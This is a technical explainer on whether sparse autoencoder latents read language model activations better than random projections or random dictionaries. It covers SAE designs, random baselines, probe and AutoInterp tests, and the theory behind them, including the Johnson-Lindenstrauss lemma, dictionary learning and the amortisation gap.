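# Sparse Autoencoder Latents and Random Projections as Ways of Reading a Model's Internal Activations

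## What the two readouts are and what a comparison can measure

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. Each layer rewrites these vectors, and the last layer uses them to predict the next token. Researchers call the vector at one layer and one token an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of the experiments, an activation holds 2,304 numbers. An activation contains much of what the model has computed about the text so far, such as its language, its topic, and whether a quotation is still open. But the numbers are unlabeled, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things.

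A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to re-express an activation as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Some latents fire on things a person can name, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences, and researchers often treat these latents as the concepts the model itself uses.

A random projection also re-expresses the activation, by multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix of random numbers. Nobody thinks the resulting coordinates are the model's concepts, so they make a useful baseline. If an SAE scores high on a quality test but random coordinates score nearly as high, the SAE's score is poor evidence that its training found anything. Whether random coordinates score that high depends a good deal on the test and on what exactly is random.

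### More features than dimensions

SAEs owe their design to a guess about how networks store things. Call a feature any property of the input that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present, each scaled by its strength. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

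$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where $x$ is the activation with its $n$ numbers, the $f_j$ are feature directions, and the strengths $a_j$ are zero for nearly every feature on any one token. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Some of the $f_j$ must therefore overlap, and a reading taken along one of them picks up a little of its neighbours.

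Sparsity makes the scheme work. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a case small enough to check by hand, in which two on/off features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Replacing negative values of $h$ with zero gives the reading of feature 1, and doing the same to $-h$ gives the reading of feature 2. The reading is wrong only when both features are on, since $h$ is then zero and both look absent. If each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, the reading recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. A linear reading of $h$, with a weight and an offset but no cut at zero, never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. Some of the random comparators below also lack a cut at zero.

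But a coordinate can respond to two features without superposition. Shi and colleagues also take two features that lie along perpendicular directions in a plane and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each coordinate now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back undoes the mixing.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to run the sum above in reverse, with neither the directions nor the strengths known in advance. It has two parts. The encoder computes a code $z$, one entry per latent, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

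$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts both weight matrices and both offsets to make the loss small. In the standard version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

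The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in the code, which pushes them towards zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Older sparse coding methods found each input's code by solving a separate optimisation problem. An SAE predicts the code with one matrix multiplication and one thresholding step. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is why the approach scales to modern language models.

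Each latent thus has two directions. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the latent fires, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what it then contributes to the reconstruction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, initialise the encoder as the decoder's transpose, so the two directions start out equal but can diverge during training.

SAE designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$. The original ReLU version sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for sparsity, but the penalty also shrinks the remaining values. TopK needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, which fixes the average number of active latents per token but allows the number to vary between tokens. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold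 for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets values below it to zero.

Two numbers describe how an SAE trades sparsity against accuracy. L0 is the mean number of latents active per token. Korznikov and colleagues train SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and report many of their results at an L0 of 160, so that about one latent in 460 is active on a typical token. The average conceals a lot of variation: Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, study latents that fire on 10 to 50 per cent of all tokens. Explained variance is the other number,

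$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always answering with the mean activation.

Low reconstruction error and a low L0 don't guarantee that the latents are any good. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, exactly one of which fires at a time. It could assign a latent to every point in the space and reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1, yet have no interesting structure. Squared error also measures only how far the reconstruction lies from the activation, and *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this differs from whether a property of interest can still be predicted from the reconstruction. A small error in the wrong direction can erase a property that accounts for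 little of the variance.

### What is random and what is trained

A readout is anything simple computed from a set of coordinates of the activation, such as a classifier, a score or a similarity. The SAE's latents are one such set. At least six random alternatives are in use, and they randomise different things. The first row of the table shows the trained SAE for reference.

| Set-up | Encoder directions (when a coordinate responds) | Threshold or sparsity rule | Decoder directions (what a coordinate writes back) |
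|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | learned | learned, or a top-k rule | learned |
| Dense random projection | random, fixed | none | none |
| Random dictionary | random, fixed | threshold or top-k rule, set by hand | none needed |
| Randomly initialised SAE | random, untrained | starting value, or tuned to a target L0 | random, untrained |
| Frozen encoder | random, fixed | learned | learned |
| Frozen decoder | learned | learned | random, fixed |
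| Soft-frozen decoder | learned | learned | random start, then held at a cosine of at least 0.8 to it |

The last three rows are the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, who found them close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. Two of the three have a trained encoder, so it is wrong to describe their results as "random directions do as well as an SAE", as people sometimes do. The latents are $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, which is computed with the encoder alone. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder is still fully trained, and at 73,728 latents and 2,304 dimensions it has about 170 million learned weights. The random decoder influences those weights, because the encoder has to find latent values for which the random directions add up to the activation, but the resulting readout is still learned.

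The frozen encoder is much closer to a random projection. Each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and training can change only the threshold at which the latent activates. The decoder is still trained, so any test that edits latents and writes the result back into the model uses a trained component.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. Each column can rotate until its cosine with its starting direction falls to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Up to 36 per cent of its squared length may then be orthogonal to that direction, which leaves room for learning. The column still closely resembles its starting point compared with two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

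The three rows with no training raise a different problem. A dense random projection differs from an SAE in having random directions and no threshold, so if it does worse than the SAE, either difference could be the cause. The example of two features on one line showed how much a cut at zero can recover without a learned direction. A random dictionary has a threshold, so comparing it with an SAE better isolates the effect of the directions, provided that the two have the same width and L0. A randomly initialised SAE with its threshold tuned to a target L0 is equivalent to a random dictionary with an unused decoder attached. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes both an untuned and a tuned version among its controls.

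Random directions can depend on the model to different degrees. Korznikov and colleagues draw their starting directions in two ways. One samples uniformly from the sphere. The other samples from a Gaussian with the same covariance as 100,000 real activations, which favours directions along which the activations vary most. Directions of the second kind carry information about the model even though no training is involved.

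### Four questions, and one example

Suppose a two-dimensional space contains two features, with values $f_1$ and $f_2$, that are each active half the time, independently of each other. Feature 1 lies along the first axis and feature 2 along the second. Suppose also that an SAE has found exactly these axes, with latents $z_1$ and $z_2$. The comparison basis rotates the axes by 45 degrees, which gives the coordinates $u_1 = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (f_2 - f_1)/\sqrt{2}$.

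| Features on | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| only 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The task is to detect whether feature 1 is on. A classifier that uses both coordinates is always right in either basis, because $f_1 = z_1$ and also $f_1 = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A classifier limited to one coordinate is still always right if it uses $z_1$. But $u_1$ is 0.71 for both "only 1" and "only 2", and $u_2$ has the same value for "neither" and "both", so a threshold on either is right in at most three of the four cases. The two bases therefore both score 100 per cent when the classifier can use two coordinates, but 100 and 75 per cent when it can use only one.

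A rotation of 45 degrees is the worst case. After a 30-degree rotation, one of the new coordinates is $0.87f_1 + 0.5f_2$, and a threshold of 0.7 on it reads feature 1 perfectly. If features are perpendicular, are either on or off, and occur in every combination, a single coordinate is enough exactly when the absolute value of its weight on the wanted feature exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its other weights. In two dimensions, nearly every rotation gives such a coordinate. This is harder with three features. The direction (0.71, 0.5, 0.5) has its largest weight on feature 1, but it gives 0.71 when only feature 1 is on and 1.0 when only the other two are on, so no threshold can pick out feature 1. With thousands of features, almost no random direction meets the condition.

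The usual test of whether information is present is a full linear probe, a classifier trained on labeled examples to predict a property from a weighted sum of all the coordinates. Random projections do well on this test almost by construction. A projection with at least as many coordinates as the activation is practically certain to be invertible, so any weights that work on the activation have an equivalent on the projection. We should therefore expect a tie on a full probe, and we learn little about either basis from one. Success also doesn't show that the model uses the property. Shi and colleagues point out that networks with random weights already make a wide range of properties linearly readable.

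A fair comparison sets a full probe against another full probe, or one coordinate against another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) instead compares a full probe with a single SAE latent, in a physics model whose representation has 256 dimensions. The probe has the labels and can combine all 256 dimensions, so one would expect it to predict better than one latent that the SAE learned without labels, and such a result doesn't show that the SAE failed.

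**Does it sit in few coordinates?** The toy bases differed on this question, and the standard measure is the k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only $k$ latents. SAEBench, the evaluation suite that Karvonen and colleagues built for SAEs, ranks latents by the difference between their mean values on positive and negative examples, then fits the classifier on the top $k$, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 or 5. For $k = 1$, Gao and colleagues search more exhaustively by fitting a one-variable classifier to every latent for each of 61 yes/no tasks and recording the best.

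Either way, the choice of latent depends on the labels. With 73,728 candidates, some random directions will match a given concept fairly well by chance. A trained SAE and a random dictionary of the same width are comparable because they offer the same number of candidates, whereas a wide SAE would have an advantage over a narrow random projection simply by offering more.

The AutoInterp score measures how well a short description of a latent predicts which text activates it. Asking people to describe thousands of latents is slow, so researchers use a language model instead. Korznikov and colleagues pick 200 latents at random. For each one, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives up to 15 of the text passages that activate the latent most strongly and writes a short description. A separate copy of the model then uses the description to classify 100 new passages, of which 50 activate the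 latent and 50 are random passages that don't. The score is its accuracy, so guessing would earn about 0.5.

A latent can score well on this test without representing a single concept. In the toy example, $u_1$ is above zero whenever at least one of the two features is on. A judge given the description "feature 1 or feature 2" would predict the firing of $u_1$ without error, even though $u_1$ fails as a one-coordinate probe for either feature. A description can also score well when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an older scoring method gave high marks to the explanation "fires on stop". Random control passages offer limited protection against this, since few of them will contain the word "stop".

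**Does changing the coordinates change behaviour?** The first three measures don't involve the model's output, but RAVEL does. Huang and colleagues introduced this test in *RAVEL* (2024), and SAEBench includes a version adapted for SAEs. Take the fact "Paris is in the country of France". Researchers run the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They decode the altered latents, put the result back into the model and let it continue the text. If the edit works, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

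The RAVEL score of an SAE is the average of Cause, the rate at which an edit changes the intended attribute, and Isolation, the rate at which it leaves the other attributes unchanged. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and close to 1 on Isolation, so it scores about 0.5 overall. The baseline is therefore about 0.5, not 0, and two methods that both score near 0.5 may have tied because neither did anything.

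The rotated basis shows why Isolation is measured. If only feature 1 is on and we overwrite $u_1$ with its value from an input where both features are off, the activation moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). This removes only half of feature 1 and shifts feature 2, which should not have changed, to −0.5. Overwriting $z_1$ instead would have removed feature 1 and left feature 2 unchanged. RAVEL is also the only one of the four measures that uses the decoder, so it can penalise a frozen decoder directly. A random decoder affects probe and AutoInterp scores only through its effect on the encoder during training.

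### How small a gap counts

Whether two scores are tied depends on how much each would change if the same test were rerun. Chanin ran each SAEBench measure five times on one fixed SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed, and calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that can be trusted at the 95 per cent level. That difference is 0.035 for the standard one-latent probe, 0.004 for a newer version of the probe that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, 0.016 for AutoInterp, and 0.004 for the averaged RAVEL score.

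These thresholds are lower bounds because they leave out the variation from retraining the SAE, which can be far larger. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their fully trained BatchTopK SAE with three seeds, the RAVEL score had a standard deviation of 0.049, more than ten times the smallest gap one could trust based on Chanin's figure. Changing the seed can easily produce a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between a trained SAE and a random baseline.

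## What theory says random projections preserve and learned dictionaries can add

A random projection changes every number in an activation but keeps the distances between activations nearly the same. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved the basic result in 1984. Take any $N$ points in a space of $d$ dimensions and choose an error $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Some linear map $R$ into $m$ dimensions then satisfies

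$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2 \le \lVert Rx-Ry\rVert_2^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2, \qquad m = O(\varepsilon^{-2}\log N),$$

for every pair of points $x$ and $y$. The original dimension $d$ doesn't appear in the bound.

A matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, scaled by $1/\sqrt{m}$, approximately preserves pairwise distances with high probability. Each row gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of a squared distance, and averaging the $m$ estimates leaves a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/m}$. The chance that one pair is off by more than $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially with $m$, so the required $m$ grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proves that, for nearly every $\varepsilon$ of interest, no map, linear or not, can improve on this number of dimensions by more than a constant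 factor.

A standard proof of the lemma gives $m = 4\ln N/(\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3)$ as enough coordinates to keep all squared distances among $N$ points within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their original values. For 100,000 activations, that is about 1,770 coordinates to keep them within 25 per cent, and about 9,900 to keep them within 10 per cent. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 dimensions, so the lemma is not much use for compressing it. But a projection as wide as the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, with 73,728 coordinates, keeps squared distances within 4 per cent.

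The lemma also supports the theory behind SAEs. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites it to explain that superposition is possible because a space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions.

### Why a linear probe loses nothing

Full linear probes should perform equally well on an activation and on a wide random projection of it, because the projection can be undone with probability 1. Let $R$ have $m \ge d$ rows of independent Gaussian entries. The determinant of its first $d$ rows is a polynomial in those entries that is not zero everywhere, so it equals zero with probability 0. The columns of $R$ are therefore linearly independent with probability 1, and the matrix $R^{+} = (R^\top R)^{-1}R^\top$ then satisfies $R^{+}Rx = x$ for every $x$.

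Now take any linear probe on the activation, with weights $w$ and offset $b$. Give a probe on the projection the weights $v = (R^{+})^\top w$ and the same offset. Its output is

$$v^\top (Rx) + b = w^\top R^{+}Rx + b = w^\top x + b,$$

which is what the first probe computes. The converse also holds, because a weighted sum of the projected coordinates is a weighted sum of the original ones. The two sets of coordinates allow exactly the same linear classifiers.

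This equivalence holds for a probe with no penalty on its weights. A penalty on the squared size of the weights applies to $v$ rather than $w$, so it can lead to different classifiers in the two bases. The difference is small for a wide projection. With 73,728 coordinates and 2,304 dimensions, the scaled matrix multiplies the length of every vector by a factor between about $1-\sqrt{d/m} = 0.82$ and $1+\sqrt{d/m} = 1.18$. A square random matrix shrinks some directions almost to zero, and a probe that relies on those directions needs very large weights, which the penalty discourages. Limiting the number of coordinates a probe can use breaks the equivalence at any width, because $v$ usually has no zero entries even when the probe on the activation uses a single coordinate.

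### What a threshold changes

The proof of invertibility doesn't apply to a random dictionary, which sets most coordinates to zero. At an L0 of 160, the code has 160 non-zero values, too few to determine the activation's 2,304 values, and each zero only gives an upper limit on one coordinate. A probe on the code may therefore lack information that is available to a probe on the dense projection.

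But the cut also lets a linear probe compute new functions. In the earlier example with two features and the rotated coordinate $u_2 = (f_2-f_1)/\sqrt{2}$, no linear probe on the activation can detect whether exactly one feature is on. It would have to score "only 1" and "only 2" above its threshold and "neither" and "both" below it, but the first two scores always have the same sum as the last two. Cutting both $u_2$ and $-u_2$ at zero and adding the results gives $|f_2-f_1|/\sqrt{2}$, which is 0.71 when exactly one feature is on and zero otherwise. A full probe on a random dictionary can therefore beat a full probe on the activation itself.

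Dasgupta and Tosh (2020), in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, study an encoding based on the sensory systems of several organisms. It multiplies the input by a wide random matrix and records only which $k$ coordinates of the result are largest. They prove that a linear function of this binary code can approximate any continuous function of the input if the number of coordinates, $m$, is large enough. Roughly, each coordinate marks a region of the input space, and a linear readout gives each region its own weight, like a lookup table with overlapping cells. Sinha (2026), in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, shows that a simple linear function of the same kind of code estimates how densely the data fill each part of the space, at the best possible rate.

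"Large enough" here means a width exponential in $d$, which is a severe requirement in 2,304 dimensions. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026), which compares learned codes with fixed random ones, notes that its widths do not grow exponentially with $d$, and an expansion factor of 32 also falls far short. Dasgupta and Tosh also prove better bounds for random maps that fit the distribution of the data. Their theorems concern readouts that use the whole code and do not imply that any single random coordinate matches a concept.

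### How close a random direction comes by chance

For a single coordinate, what matters is how well the best random direction lines up with a given feature. Fix a feature direction and draw $m$ directions uniformly from the sphere in $d$ dimensions. The share of the sphere whose cosine with the feature exceeds $t$ is roughly $(1-t^2)^{(d-1)/2}$. Among $m$ draws we expect about one beyond $t$ when this share equals $1/m$, which gives

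$$t_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{1-m^{-2/(d-1)}}.$$

The formula slightly overestimates the best cosine because it omits a factor from the size of the cap. The last column of the table instead gives the median best cosine from the exact distribution.

| Random directions $m$ | Dimensions $d$ | Best cosine, formula | Best cosine, exact median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,728 | 2,304 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
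| 73,728 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The first row uses the size of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, and the second uses the size of their synthetic test. In the full space of Gemma-2-2B, even the closest of 73,728 random directions is nearly perpendicular to a given feature. Extra width barely helps because the formula depends on $m$ only through its logarithm. Doubling the dictionary raises the formula's value from 0.098 to 0.101, and a cosine of 0.5 would take about $10^{144}$ directions. Korznikov and colleagues use a similar bound to argue that a soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to reach a given feature.

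The third row is a made-up case that shows why the full dimension can mislead. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose that 50 directions carried all the variance, in equal shares. A random readout $r^\top x$ would then depend on the activation only through the part of $r$ inside that 50-dimensional subspace, and this part is itself a uniformly random direction there. The best of 73,728 random readouts would have a correlation of about 0.56 with any feature in the subspace, compared with 0.09 when the variance is even. When the variance tails off gradually, the corresponding effective dimension is

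$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. Two random readouts of the same activations typically have a squared correlation of about $1/d_{\text{eff}}$.

Uneven variance helps random directions find features that account for a lot of the variance, perhaps including the language or topic of a text. It makes features in the remaining directions harder to find, because the high-variance directions dominate every random coordinate. A benchmark of broad topics would therefore overstate how well random directions find features in general.

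Directions drawn with the activations' covariance can favour high variance so heavily that many coordinates respond to the same few things. Korznikov and colleagues found that a frozen encoder on Gemma-2-2B had a lower one-latent probe score with these directions than with uniform directions in three of four set-ups.

### What learning could add

If the model really has sparse linear features, learning their directions should reduce interference. Suppose 160 features are active on a token, each with strength 1, and their directions are effectively random in 2,304 dimensions. Projecting onto the true direction of one active feature gives 1 plus noise from the other 159, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{159/2304} = 0.26$. The best of the 73,728 random directions picks up the same noise but only 0.09 of the signal. On a balanced yes/no task, a threshold halfway between the two averages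 is right about 97 per cent of the time with the true direction and 57 per cent with the best random one.

In the same example, the five best random directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and an optimal combination of them has a cosine of about 0.19 with the feature. This raises the accuracy to about 64 per cent. Recovering the rest requires combining a great many random coordinates, so the concept does not sit in just a few coordinates of a random dictionary.

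Concentration should also reduce the number of labels needed. Fitting a weight for each of $d$ dimensions takes a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, while the number needed to pick the best of $m$ coordinates grows with $\log m$, and $\ln 73{,}728$ is about 11. A few dozen labels may therefore be enough to find a latent that matches the concept, if there is one. If there isn't, the search will still return a latent, but the readout will be poor however many labels are used.

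The predicted advantage of learning is much larger than the measured one. On Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.72 with one latent, and the version with a frozen random encoder scored 0.64. The trained SAE is far below the predicted 97 per cent and the random encoder is above the predicted 57, so the idealised picture must be wrong in at least two ways. Uneven variance could account for the random encoder's score. The trained SAE's score suggests either that it hasn't found the true directions or that the tested concepts don't correspond to single directions.

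### Linearity and sparsity

A single SAE latent can match a concept only if the concept has the right shape in activation space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives that shape from the region where a latent is above zero. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. A TopK latent must also rank among the k largest to be active, so its region depends on angle. TopK also fixes the number of active latents, which amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

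Some concepts break these assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues point to features whose meaning depends on magnitude, and to days of the week, which language models arrange around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. In their experiments on synthetic data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the design's assumptions. For example, a concept might be present only when the strength along some direction lies between 1 and 2. A half-space that includes this band also includes everything above it, so no single ReLU latent can match the concept, though two latents with thresholds at 1 and 2 could isolate it together. The coordinates of a thresholded random dictionary are half-spaces too. Learning therefore loses much of its advantage on one-latent tests where linearity fails, while a probe on many random coordinates can still approximate a curved boundary.

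The case for learning a dictionary also assumes that few features are active at once. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, features can be recovered if at most $K$ of $N$ are active, the dictionary is known, and the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $K\log(N/K)$. For 160 active features out of 73,728, the expression $K\log(N/K)$ is about 980, well below Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions if the constant is near 1. But the researchers chose the 160, and nobody knows how many features the model has active on a token. The frequently firing latents that Sun and colleagues studied suggest that some of what the model represents isn't sparse.

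The same calculation applies to the synthetic test of Korznikov and colleagues, which has 3,200 features, about 20 of them active, in 100 dimensions. $K\ln(N/K)$ is 101 for this test, which puts it at the edge of what the theory covers even when the dictionary is known. The test is therefore demanding, but the edge isn't a hard limit, since one of their four SAE designs recovered nearly every direction when all features were equally common.

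A random dictionary has no trouble with the geometric condition behind these results. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property, which Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, writes as

$$(1-\delta_k)\lVert z\rVert_2^2 \le \lVert Wz\rVert_2^2 \le (1+\delta_k)\lVert z\rVert_2^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries, where $W$ is the dictionary and $\delta_k$ is a constant below 1. If it holds for codes with $2k$ entries, two different codes with $k$ entries can't produce the same activation. O'Neill and colleagues note that random Gaussian matrices satisfy the property readily.

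Mendoza-Smith's SAE uses a decoder with a fixed random mask, so that only a few entries in each column are learned. He proves that sparse codes are unique for such a decoder if the mask spreads the columns widely enough and no column puts too much weight on a few entries. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, a decoder with seven learned entries per column has 293 times fewer learned values than a full one. The SAE with this decoder keeps 84 per cent of the full SAE's score on a measure of how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstructed activations. He doesn't claim that the trained SAEs meet the conditions of his proof.

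The uniqueness guarantee covers only activations that are exact sums of a few dictionary directions. If the model builds its activations from other directions, there is no reason for them to be sums of only a few random ones. Unique codes are therefore not evidence that the dictionary's directions are true features.

### When the data determine the dictionary

An SAE has to find both the dictionary and the codes, which is harder than finding the codes for a known dictionary. Without sparsity, the problem has no unique solution, because for any invertible matrix $A$, the dictionary $WA$ with codes $A^{-1}z$ gives the same activations as $W$ with codes $z$. Sparsity helps because most choices of $A$ turn sparse codes into dense ones.

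Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied dictionaries with exactly as many elements as dimensions. They proved that if the codes are random and sparse, on the order of $n\log n$ samples are enough to determine them uniquely, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. If the codes are sparse enough, an algorithm finds both the codes and the dictionary in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't apply to the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained, because these have 32 times as many elements as dimensions. Their 500 million training tokens do far exceed $n\log n$, which is about 18,000 for $n = 2304$.

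Guarantees for larger dictionaries require much sparser codes. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, a 2013 paper, gives conditions for recovering a dictionary of $r$ elements in $d$ dimensions. Approximate recovery needs the number of active elements to be at most of order $d^{1/4}$ and $r^{1/4}$, and exact recovery needs at most $d^{1/5}$ and $r^{1/6}$. Ignoring constants, 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 elements allow about seven active elements for approximate recovery and about five for exact recovery. The SAEs use 160, which is far too many. They do have enough data, since the sample requirement, of order $r(\log r+\log d)$, comes to about 1.4 million.

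Other guarantees require a starting dictionary close to the true one. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes one for methods that alternate between updating the codes and updating the dictionary. With such a start and enough observations, these methods can recover both. An SAE that starts from random directions in 2,304 dimensions does not start close to the true dictionary.

Real features may also violate the assumption of random codes. If two features always appear together at the same relative strength, the data contain only the sum of their directions, and no method can separate them. A single latent for the pair reconstructs the activations just as well with fewer active latents, so it gives a lower training loss. Features that usually appear together cause a milder version of this problem.

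Even when the data determine the right dictionary, finding it may take too much computation. Korznikov and colleagues cite Tillmann's 2014 proof that dictionary learning is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Typical cases may still be easy, and the positive results show that some are. Overall, the theory neither guarantees that an SAE of the usual size and sparsity finds the model's features nor proves that it can't.

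### The limit of a one-step encoder

An SAE could have the right dictionary and still give the wrong codes. O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-step ReLU encoder can't recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

The proof assumes a perfect encoder and derives a contradiction from codes with one or two active features. When only feature 1 is active, the value before the ReLU must equal the feature's strength at latent 1 and be zero or negative at every other latent. The same holds for feature 2 and latent 2. When both are active, linearity makes the values before the ReLU the sum of those in the two separate cases. The value at latent 1 must still equal the strength of feature 1, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero there, not a negative amount. The same argument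 applies to every pair, so each feature affects only its own latent. With $N$ features, that requires a matrix of rank $N$, but the signal has passed through a space of $M < N$ dimensions, so the rank is at most $M$. The earlier example of two features sharing a single number is the smallest case.

The theorem covers exact recovery of all possible sparse codes in a single pass. It doesn't rule out an encoder that is nearly right on nearly all real inputs. O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE with codes optimised separately for each input, in a small synthetic test with 16 features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. Neither method was given the dictionary. The optimised codes' correlation with the true codes was more than 10 per cent higher than the SAE's.

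They also trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, and measured how accurately written descriptions predicted when each latent fired. An encoder with a hidden layer reached a median score of 0.83, while the standard SAE and a method that optimised each input separately reached about 0.6. They suspect poor tuning lowered the last method's score. On this evidence, better inference doesn't reliably give latents that are easier to describe.

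Getting better codes also requires a good dictionary. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic activations, froze the decoders, and replaced the encoder's codes with codes optimised for each input. With 3,072 true features, the ReLU SAE's decoder directions had a mean cosine of 0.98 with the true feature directions, and optimisation raised the correlation between its codes and the true codes from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 true features, the mean cosine was only 0.37, and optimisation raised the correlation only from 0.157 to 0.168. A random dictionary is even further from the true one, so we shouldn't expect a better encoder to make a random dictionary's individual latents match features.

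### An earlier comparison, on images

Researchers in computer vision faced much the same question fifteen years ago. Sparse coding was outperforming simpler methods at recognising objects, but it wasn't clear whether the improvement came from the learned dictionary or the way of computing the codes. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated the two effects by pairing many dictionaries with many encoders. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they cut the images into patches of 108 numbers, built dictionaries of 1,600 elements, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting codes.

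One kind of random dictionary held Gaussian noise. The other held patches picked at random from the training images, which takes no learning but does use the data. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent. "Threshold" is a one-step encoder with a fixed cut-off, and "sparse coding" optimises the code for each input. The last row shows results for a dictionary built by vector quantisation, a fast method similar to clustering.

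| Dictionary | CIFAR-10, threshold | CIFAR-10, sparse coding | NORB, sparse coding | Caltech 101, sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 73.2 | 74.0 | 93.8 | 67.2 |
| Random patches | 78.1 | 76.6 | 95.0 | 72.6 |
| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5 | 78.5 | 94.1 | 72.6 |
| Learned by vector quantisation | 78.9 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 71.9 |

Random patches came within about two points of the learned dictionaries in every comparison and had the best result of the four on NORB, a set of cluttered images of toys. They also beat a sparse autoencoder of the time, which reached 76.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the threshold encoder. Coates and Ng concluded that a dictionary only needs to cover the input space roughly, so that some elements lie near any input. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries.

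Gaussian noise did about five points worse than random patches on CIFAR-10 and Caltech 101. Uneven variance can't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, because Coates and Ng first rescaled the patches to have equal variance in every direction. The random patches must have captured some other structure in the data. The experiment is therefore weak support for the claim that purely random directions match learned ones, although it does show that an elaborate learning algorithm may add little to a sample of the data.

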